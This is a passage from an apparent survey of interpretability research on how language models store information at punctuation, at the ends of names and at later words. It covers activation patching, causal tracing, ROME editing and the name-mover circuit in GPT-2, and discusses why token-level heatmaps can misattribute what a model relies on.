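To measure how much the commas contributed, Tigges and colleagues patched in value vectors from a story with the two tastes swapped, so that John loves parties and Mary hates them.

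| Value vectors taken from the exchanged story | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both preference phrases, including their commas | −75% |
| Both phrases, with the commas held at their original values | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

Holding the commas fixed blocks the route through them, so the 38% is the effect of the phrases by other routes. The intervention in the last row keeps the words the same and changes only what later positions can read at the commas. The two effects are almost equal and add up to the 75%, which suggests that neither route was just a backup for the other. The remaining 25% may have come partly from the second half of each sentence, since "avoids them" also reveals John's taste.

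Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights during these edits, so every head kept the weights it had computed on the original story and only the copied content changed. Otherwise the model could have responded to an altered comma by attending elsewhere, as when a knockout in the earlier worked example shifted attention from the comma to "loves". Freezing therefore isolates what the commas supply through the original attention weights.

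The 37% also applies only when the model can't adjust its attention. If it could, the same edit might have a smaller or larger effect. The experiment leaves out any influence of sentiment on where the heads attend, and it doesn't explain how the heads at the second "John" pick out John's comma and not Mary's.

The heads that responded most to patched commas were partly different from those that responded most to patched phrases, though one head responded strongly to both. The model may therefore have learned to read stored sentiment as a separate ability, rather than as a side effect of having heads that attend to emotional words.

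Punctuation mattered more as the story got longer. In another version, each preference was a short sentence, such as "John loves parties", followed by irrelevant details about a hat. Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of patching the full stops after the preferences by the effect of patching the phrases before those full stops.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
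|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no filler, the full stops had less than a third of the phrases' effect, and with 22 tokens of filler they had 15% more than the phrases. The full stops may not have become more influential in absolute terms, because the ratio would also rise if the phrases' effect shrank. Tigges and colleagues call the result a first step, and it covers only four lengths of one kind of story. If the trend continues, though, heatmaps of hidden states would be least reliable on long documents, which are also the hardest for users to check by reading.

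### Commas in real film reviews

Because templates put a comma where a model could use one, Tigges and colleagues turned to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and checked whether Pythia-2.8b preferred "positive" or "negative". They kept only the reviews that had at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they either removed the sentiment direction or overwrote the commas entirely.

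| Change to the hidden states | Change in logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Random directions removed at every token | less than 1% | above 99% |
| Sentiment direction removed at every token | −71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Each comma's state replaced with the average comma state | −17% | 81% |

The model's accuracy was 50 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of that margin. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the margin. Since 18 is 47% of 38, Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the model's use of the direction passes through commas.

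That conclusion depends on using accuracy. By the logit difference, commas account for 18 of 71 points, only about a quarter. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer flips, so a small loss of sentiment in a close case can count as much as a complete reversal in a clear one. The logit difference measures how far the model's preference moved, so a quarter is probably the better estimate of how much sentiment the commas carried. That is still a lot for punctuation, especially since nobody had selected reviews in which a comma follows an emotional phrase.

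The random-direction control matters because accuracy started at 100%, so any disturbance might have lowered it. The control shows that removing a direction isn't harmful in itself. But it is fairly weak, since a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions will usually overlap very little with anything the model uses. Removing the sentiment direction at an equal number of ordinary words would be a stronger test of whether commas are special.

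The last row of the table is useful because it doesn't rely on the sentiment direction. Replacing a comma's whole state with an average removes everything specific to that review, but it did almost exactly as much damage as removing only the sentiment direction. So for this task, the sentiment score was probably most of what mattered at the commas.

A heatmap that scores middle-layer states by sentiment could therefore colour a comma strongly. The comma's state would indeed hold sentiment information, but that information would have come from the words before it.

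### Truth at the end of a statement

A single word such as "terrible" has a sentiment by itself, but whether "Madrid is in France" is true depends on several words together. A decoder can't determine this before "France", and the full stop is the first position that confirms the statement has ended there.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements along a linear direction, and that a probe can read it at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. Their preferred probe resembles the simplest sentiment method, since it subtracts the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. They also found that changing hidden states affected the output, so the evidence goes beyond the probe's accuracy. The full stop may not be the only place that holds the judgement of truth, because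 the last word also comes late enough to hold it.

A heatmap of truth scores could mark the full stop in "Madrid is in France." as false and leave the words almost blank. Assigning that label to one word would be difficult even in principle, because changing "Madrid" to "Paris" or "France" to "Spain" makes the statement true. A replacement method would correctly credit both words.

### Full stops in three models

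Chauhan and Geiger (2024), in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, found that GPT-2 Small, after training on logic puzzles, also gathered crucial information about facts and rules at the full stops. The puzzles come from the RuleTaker dataset and are short texts such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", which a model must answer with true, false or unknown.

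This doesn't hold equally for other models. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 Small with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a decoder for programming, and Google's Gemma-2 2B. All three solved fewer than half the puzzles before fine-tuning and 93% to 96% afterwards.

Chauhan and colleagues then set hidden states to zero after one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if zeroing the full stops and the question mark ruined the answers, and as sufficient if zeroing everything else did not. In a patching test, they replaced the state at the first full stop with one from another puzzle and asked about that puzzle's first sentence. If the model's answer matched that sentence, the full stop must have carried the sentence's content.

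| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both sufficient and necessary | Effect of patching the first full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 | peaks at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | first and last | 1 of 24 | about 60% of answers follow the patch at layer 4, about 20% elsewhere |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | none | negligible |

The GPT-2 result partly reflects the question mark, whose state alone was enough for a correct answer in each of the last five layers. This would be expected if the prompts end with the question, because the model would give its answer at that position. But then the question mark should also be necessary in the last layer of every model, and it wasn't in DeepSeek or Gemma. The earlier layers are more informative about storage. The full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, and in layer 7 they were sufficient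 without the question mark. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7.

Zeroing also produced one result that is hard to explain as a loss of information. In layer 4, the question mark's state alone was enough for good accuracy, but accuracy was low when the researchers zeroed only the full stops and left the question mark intact. When they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops and restored increasing numbers of other tokens, the model did worse as more tokens were restored. They attribute this to the other tokens diluting the question mark. Whatever the reason, the full stops were "necessary" at a layer where the answer was already available elsewhere, so a drop in accuracy after zeroing a position doesn't prove that the position held the only copy of the information.

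The patching test is better evidence because it uses states that the model produced on a real puzzle. It also makes DeepSeek look less different from GPT-2. In both models, patching the words of the first sentence had a large effect in the early layers. This effect dropped sharply around layer 4, where patching the full stop had its greatest effect. One would expect this if the sentence's content moved to the full stop there. In DeepSeek, the content seems to have moved on again almost immediately. A heatmap of layer 4 would show the first sentence's content at its full stop, but a heatmap a few layers later might not.

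In Gemma, patching the words also lost most of its effect in later layers, but patching the full stop never had much effect. The information seems to have left the words without collecting at the punctuation that follows them. A method that labels each late state with its own token is therefore no safer in Gemma. It would probably mislabel states at some other position, and a user who had learned to distrust punctuation would not notice.

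It is unclear why the models differ. Chauhan and colleagues propose that models with short context windows compress information early, and they rank GPT-2's window as the smallest, followed by DeepSeek's and then Gemma's. But their own comparison of the models lists windows of about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 8,000 for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek, an order that doesn't match the results. They also mention that Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger model. Tigges and colleagues conjectured nearly the opposite, that summaries become more important as models handle longer contexts.

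Size alone is not a good explanation either, since Pythia-2.8b relied heavily on commas and is larger than Gemma-2 2B. The training on RuleTaker may matter more than the comparison suggests, because Chauhan and colleagues updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained only small added matrices in the other two models. GPT-2 therefore had more opportunity to learn a mechanism that suits these puzzles. Repeating the patching test on Gemma with the party stories would help separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

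### Reconstructing the text from one token

*LLM-Microscope*, by Razzhigaev and colleagues, covers more models and isn't limited to one property such as sentiment. They took the hidden states at a single token from all layers, combined them into one vector $e_i$, and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. Their score for token $i$ is the loss on that text:

$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

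A lower score means a better reconstruction. On Wikipedia passages, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores in all the models examined, which came from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns were consistently among the highest-scoring tokens.

This fits the idea that models use words with little content to hold context. A noun's state has to keep information about the noun, which may leave less room for anything else. But the method is a very powerful probe, so a low score doesn't show that the model uses the information. The previous section's proof about decoders also implies that the state at almost any token identifies all the text before it, so the score measures how easily a trained network can extract that text. Because the method mixes all layers, it also can't show at which layer the context arrived.

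Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that tokens with more recoverable context tend to change more linearly between layers, meaning that one matrix can roughly predict the next layer's state from the current one. This could be a sign of storage, since a state that mainly preserves text needs little further processing. The correlation was 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B but only 0.05 in Llama-3-8B, so the link doesn't hold in every model.

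A heatmap of these scores would look like the reverse of a conventional importance map, with "the" and the commas bright and the nouns dark. It would show where earlier text is easiest to recover, but not which words in that text affected an answer.

### What happens when the punctuation is gone

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter for performance by deleting them from the input. They ran four models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated prose. Deleting all punctuation lowered accuracy on MMLU by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. The losses on BABILong were larger. In the table, stop words are common function words such as "the" and "and". The last column gives the accuracy after GPT-4o deleted only the stop words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary for the meaning.

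| Model | Original text | No punctuation | No stop words | No punctuation or stop words | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0% | 37.7% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 35.9% | 33.1% | 30.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6% | 33.3% | 32.6% | 32.2% | 30.8% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as support for their view that models store context at such tokens. The evidence is weak because deleting a token removes much more than stored context. A sentence may become ambiguous without function words, and text without punctuation differs from most of the models' training data. GPT-4o's selective deletions were meant to address the ambiguity, but for Mistral and Qwen they did slightly more damage than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark. If lost storage were the main cause, deleting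 all of these tokens should have done more damage.

The same ambiguity affects heatmaps made by deleting one token at a time, because a comma's score may partly reflect its grammatical role. Replacing "loves" with "hates" avoids this, since the sentence stays grammatical and the comma stays in place.

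## Factual recall: a subject's attributes at the end of its name and in later words

The decoder GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92% after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The tower's name is four tokens in GPT-J, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", and none alone has much to do with Seattle. The decoder can combine the whole name only at "le", since at "Space" the text could still be about a space station. In experiments on several models, facts about a subject usually collected at the last token of its name, and some then moved to later words such as "city". A heatmap of hidden states could therefore attribute "Seattle" to a fragment of "Needle", or to words that would fit any city.

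### Tracing a fact to the end of a name

Causal tracing looks for the hidden states that carry a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* as a form of activation patching with three runs:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the answer.
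- In the restoration run, the noise stays, but one hidden state gets its saved value back. The model computes everything after that state as usual.

Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability when the experimenter restores state $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the state are

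$$\mathrm{TE}=P-P_*,\qquad \mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{*,h}-P_*$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J. The noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. A state that brought the probability back up to 0.5 would have an indirect effect of 0.499.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a decoder with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 points lost, nearly half, though the paper's appendix implies about 6.5 points. States at the last position of the prompt also had large effects in the final layers, as expected, since the model predicts the answer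 from that position.

Most of the effect at the end of the name seems to come from the feed-forward networks. Restoring the output of one network had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. This recovered up to 6.6 points for feed-forward outputs at the last token of the name, but only 1.6 points for attention outputs. When they held the feed-forward outputs at this token at their corrupted values, restoring an early state there lost its effect, but restoring a state from a higher layer still helped. So an early state at "le" probably helps because the middle-layer networks use it to look up facts about the tower, and the higher states already contain the result.

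The last token of the name isn't always decisive. The model's answer for the maker of Windows Media Player depended on "Windows". Its recall of Mitsubishi Electric's Tokyo headquarters didn't depend on "Electric", and its answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame". The average pattern recurred in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but the effects peaked at different layers.

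Meng and colleagues could still trace facts with two other kinds of noise, but this only partly answers the concern that noisy embeddings are unnatural input. Because the noise covers the whole name, causal tracing identifies positions that carry information about the subject but doesn't show which word in the name that information came from.

### Editing a fact where the trace points

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts in the model's weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward network as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. The key $k_*$ is the network's internal vector at the last token of the name, averaged over several contexts. ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and then replaces $W$ with

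$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the network's keys on Wikipedia text, and using it minimises the disturbance to other facts. On 10,000 test facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Hase and colleagues showed that this does not confirm that the trace had found where the model stores facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at nine layers. If the trace located the stored fact, edits should have worked best at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised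 this to only 94.8%.

This may partly be a ceiling effect, since ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for the trace to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the trace never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

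They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think causal tracing shows where hidden states carry information, but they don't think it shows which weights to edit.

For attribution, the token position matters more than the layer, and the two methods agree better on position. ROME works better on average at the last token of the name than at other tokens, although Hase and colleagues point out that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence.

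### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing shows that the state at "le" matters, but it doesn't show how "Seattle" gets from there to "of", where the model gives its answer. Geva and colleagues studied this with attention knockout on about 1,200 facts in GPT-2 XL and a similar number in GPT-J. They blocked the last position from attending to either the name or the other words, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the name in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

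From these and further tests, Geva and colleagues describe recall in three stages:

1. **Subject enrichment.** Early feed-forward networks add many facts about the subject to the state at the end of its name.
2. **Relation propagation.** The last position reads the words that say which fact the prompt asks for, such as "is in the city of".
3. **Attribute extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position read the end of the name and draw out the requested fact.

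The evidence for enrichment comes mostly from the logit lens. Geva and colleagues decoded the state at the end of each name and measured what share of the top 50 tokens were uncommon words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the end of "Iron Man", for example, layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gave "Marvel", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". The average share rose with depth to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the mean embedding of the name's tokens. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, which could exaggerate the rise. However, cancelling the early feed-forward outputs at this position cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs cut it by less than 30%, so the feed-forward networks do seem to add the facts.

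Attention has to extract the answer from the enriched state, where it isn't ready to copy. For 68% of prompts, the answer ranked first in the attention output at the last position in at least one layer. In those cases, it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens decoded from the end of the name. The share of prompts fell to 30% when the last position couldn't read any of the name, and to 38% when it could read everything except the name's last token, so most of the name's contribution came from that token. When the last position could read only that token and itself, the share was 44%, so other positions also contributed.

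Some of the 35% to 45% drop from blocking the other words could still be due to losing information that came from the name. If facts about the tower moved from its name to "city" in one layer and from "city" to "of" in a later one, blocking "of" from reading "city" would remove those facts too.

### Recalled facts and lucky guesses

These averages all come from prompts that the model answered correctly, but it may not have recalled a fact each time. A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned about the writer, or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, taken from the dataset used in the earlier studies. They judged that 510 probably involved such shortcuts, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the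 model to have memorised.

They then built separate sets of prompts for different ways of reaching an answer. The exact recall set contained prompts about well-known subjects that the model answered correctly and consistently, with no sign of a shortcut. The shortcut set contained prompts about invented names, which the model can't have learned about, that it still answered consistently. The guess set contained prompts that got plausible answers, but the answers changed when they rephrased the prompt. A control set contained ordinary sentences that didn't ask for a fact. The table shows the largest drops in the prediction's probability when they blocked the last position of GPT-2 XL from reading the subject or the other words.

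| Prediction | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guess | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

Blocking the invented names had little effect on the shortcut predictions, perhaps because some of these relied only on the wording of the prompt.

Causal tracing results also differed between the groups. Only exact recall showed a clear peak at the last token of the name in the middle layers. For guesses and ordinary text, late layers at the prompt's last position mattered most. When Saynova and colleagues mixed recall, shortcuts and guesses in equal parts, the combined results showed the peak, even though two thirds of the prompts came from groups without it. Results for two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

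This supports Meng and colleagues' account of recall, but it also means an average trace reveals little about any one prompt. If GPT-J had only guessed "Seattle", the state at "le" might have mattered much less. Individual traces can help distinguish the cases. A small classifier given only a prompt's tracing effects identified the prompt's group 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

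### The last token loses track of itself

As the state at the end of a name gains facts about the subject, the tokens in the name become harder to identify from it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at a position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of a multi-token name, accuracy for both fell sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for instance, both "Star" and "Wars" would become harder to identify from the state at "Wars".

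The first and middle tokens of names didn't show the same drop, so a shortage of names in the probes' training data can't be the whole explanation. The drop also appeared at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Feucht and colleagues think the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

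They tried to use this effect to find which token sequences a model processes as units. Their score for a sequence rises when the probes become less able to identify its own tokens between layers 1 and 9, and falls when they become less able to identify the tokens before it. On Wikipedia text, 45% of the sequences the method found in Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% in Llama-3-8b. Even in Llama-2-7b, it found fewer than 2% of all such words and names. So although the loss of token identity is clear on average, it is not a reliable way to detect individual units.

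"Erasure", the researchers' term, may also be too strong. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the tokens are almost always still recoverable from the state in principle, so the probes show only that they become harder to read with a linear map. The results also don't conflict with Li and Subramani's finding that Llama-3-8B keeps much of a word's identity, since a state can stop identifying the token "astern" while still identifying the word "northeastern". In a heatmap, though, the label "le" on a middle-layer state would poorly describe both where the state's facts came from and what it contains.

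### Subject information credited to other words

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, show how an attribution method can credit the wrong words in a prompt like this one. They extended direct logit attribution, which measures how much each part of a model adds to the logit of a particular answer. An attention head's output is a sum over the positions it reads, so they could split its contribution by position. Leaving out a final rescaling, the credit that a head at the last position gives to position $k$ is

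$$s_k=\alpha_k\,\tilde{x}_k W_V W_O\,u$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on that position, $\tilde{x}_k$ is the normalised hidden state there, and $u$ is the vector that converts the result into the answer's logit. Like Kobayashi and colleagues' length-weighted scores, this takes account of what the head copies, and it also measures how much that favours the answer. But each score still belongs to a hidden state, not a word.

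They applied the method mainly to Pythia-2.8b, using 106 short prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They called a head a subject head if the method attributed more than ten times as much of its effect to the subject as to the relation words ("plays the sport of"), and a relation head if the ratio was reversed. Mixed heads fell between the two. After they excluded a few components that worked against the answer, subject heads contributed 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward networks 30%.

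These heads are less selective than Geva and colleagues' third stage suggests. Some subject heads promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. Relation heads promote many sports, whichever athlete is in the prompt. The model outputs the right answer because both groups promote it. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that read from the subject more strongly when the prompt was about the kind of fact they supply, and all of those heads supply countries.

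The attribution goes wrong in the mixed heads. The table shows the credit for the right answer in one of them, head 15 in layer 22.

| Athlete | Answer | Credit from the name | Credit from "plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 |
| Mike Trout | baseball | 0.522 | 0.603 |
| Tom Brady | football | 0.893 | 0.561 |

The positions of "plays the sport of" supplied 72% of this head's support for "basketball". These words are the same in all three prompts, but the sport their positions supported most changed with the athlete, so the states there must have contained information about the athlete by layer 22.

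Some of the credit may still belong to the relation words. In the Jordan prompt, they contributed 1.026 to "basketball", but also 1.082 to "games" and 0.990 to "sports". Most of the 1.026 may therefore be what the head would add for any word about sport.

To separate the two sources, Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention to the name from every relation word except the last. They left the last word, "of", unblocked because the model produces its answer there, and the answer depends on the subject. Any credit the earlier relation words still received for the answer could then not come from the name. For example, if their credit fell from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.2 would belong to the name and 0.4 to the relation words.

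The published results are ranks rather than amounts of credit. Each rank is the right answer's position when the whole vocabulary is sorted by the credit each token gets from the relation words, with 0 as the top. The table shows six of the 18 combinations of head and prompt.

| Head | Subject of the prompt | Rank before knockout | Rank after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 23 | The Colosseum | 0 | 77 |
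| Layer 23, head 22 | The Colosseum | 0 | 15 |
| Layer 22, head 15 | Tom Brady | 0 | 9 |
| Layer 22, head 15 | Mike Trout | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 22, head 15 | Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 18, head 25 | Mike Trout | 129 | 84 |

According to the paper's text, the relation words' contribution increases after the knockout, but in its table the rank number increases, which means that the answer moved down the list. The answer moved down in 11 of the 18 cases, stayed in place in four and moved up in three.

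The average change was a drop of 167 places, but the median change was only two places. The average comes almost entirely from one head, which ranked "India" 22,594th for the Taj Mahal before the knockout and 25,454th afterwards, too low to help either time. In the first Colosseum case, "Italy" fell from first to 77th, so much of the relation words' apparent support for "Italy" probably came from the name. For Michael Jordan, "basketball" rose from second to first, which fits the suspicion that most of its apparent support was general support for sports.

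The result was clearer in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b, where a head that read only the relation words still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked all the relation words from reading the name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player and no longer favoured the right one. In Pythia-2.8b, relation heads mostly didn't favour the right answer even without this blocking. Larger models may therefore move more subject information into later words, but two models are not enough to establish a trend. Chughtai and colleagues also warn that their method could mislead more on longer prompts, where models have more positions to store information.

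A replacement method avoids this error. Swapping "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower" changes both what the last position receives directly from the name and what it receives through the relation words, so the method attributes both effects to the name.

### Other architectures

Mamba models carry information forward in a running state that each new token updates, instead of using ordinary attention. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) rewrote this computation as a table of how much each position draws on each earlier one, then set chosen entries to zero. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly. Blocking the last position from drawing on the subject lowered the answer's probability most in the later-middle layers of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The newer transformer families Llama 3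 and Mistral followed the same pattern.

GPT-2 depended on the relation words mainly in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later ones. The order that Geva and colleagues found, with the relation read before the subject, may therefore be specific to transformers.

One result suggests caution about knockouts in Mamba. Blocking the last position from reading itself in the final layers of Mamba-1 raised the answer's probability to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues could not explain this. It is hard to see how removing information could make the model almost certain of the right answer, so the knockout may be disturbing the model in some other way.

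Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in hidden tokens. They typically let every position attend to every other, so any token in "The Space Needle" could gather information from the whole name. Still, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that causal tracing found an early site at the subject's last token in all four models tested, again mainly in the feed-forward networks. One-way attention may therefore not be the only reason that facts collect there, although some diffusion models are initialized from trained decoders and could have kept the pattern from them. Multiplying each hidden state by its gradient picked out the same position and layers, so a gradient method applied to hidden states can also find where the fact is carried.

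## Names and objects: circuits that read one word's information at another word

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To choose "Mary" over "John", it has to use the fact that "John" occurs twice, which neither occurrence contains by itself. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that the model computes this fact at the second "John" and that later attention heads read it there. Those heads rely less on the name "John" than on information about where the name first appeared. A heatmap that showed them reading "John" would suggest that they rely mainly on the name.

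Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes everything that depends on the edited state, so it can't show whether one head affects another directly or through a third. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, the method behind the sentiment circuit in GPT-2 Small, to separate the two. The experimenter picks a sender head and a receiver, which can be the final logits or the queries, keys or values of later heads:

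1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original again with every head frozen at its saved output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name version. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the original once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

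Freezing the other heads blocks every path through them. The outputs of feed-forward networks can still change, so a "direct" path can include them. The three-name sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so a drop in the logit difference shows how much the path contributed to telling the two names apart. Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards.

### From the last word back to the second "John"

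Three heads in layers 9 and 10 do most to raise the score for "Mary" at the last word, "to". On average, these name mover heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues fed them the state at a name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. An attention map of these heads correctly identifies the word they copy, but it gives little weight to either "John", even though the model needs the repetition of "John" to choose between the names.

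Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower those names' logits. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them on ordinary web text. When earlier layers already predict a word that occurs in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. This behavior accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. Averaging all attention maps would count these two heads as support for "Mary" even though they lower its logit.

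The name movers favour "Mary" because of their queries at the last word. Path patching to those queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John"). Patching all four paths made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". The attention map alone might suggest that they fetch the name "John" to reduce the name movers' attention to it.

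The heads pass on the name, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, but they also pass on a position signal about where the name first occurred. To compare the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. For example, swapping the first two names inverts the position signal, while using random names makes the token signal irrelevant. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

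| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal. When the position signal was inverted and the name was correct, the model gave "John" the higher probability.

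The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John" directly, so its position must reach them through the second. Path patching identified four earlier heads that affect the values they read there. Two are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Even earlier heads have already recorded at "went" that the previous word was "John", and the induction heads match this record to the second "John". Their attention map would suggest that the verb matters, but they probably use "went" only because it follows the first "John".

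Patching these four heads with altered position signals had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching the same four heads from sentences with a different repeated name in the same places had less than 8% as much effect. So later heads hardly use the name from this route, even though a map of the duplicate token heads would look as if the name were being copied from one "John" to the other. The later heads presumably get the name from the second "John", where it was from the start.

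### What the model records at the second "John"

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied the position signal using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set, in the hope that each direction has a clear meaning. Three directions in layer 5 mattered for this task, and all three seemed to be active on repeated names that had earlier stood just before or just after "and". This is a simpler signal than Wang and colleagues expected, which was mainly the distance between the two "John"s.

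They then tested this without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. These sentences matched the original only in whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". After the replacement, 93% of the logit difference remained, with 0% defined as the result of zeroing the outputs. When the replacements came from a sentence that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", 43% remained.

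The model therefore seems to record roughly that this name appeared earlier, after the "and". That is enough to find the other name in these sentences, because each one joins its two names with "and". It might not work in a sentence with three names or a different structure.

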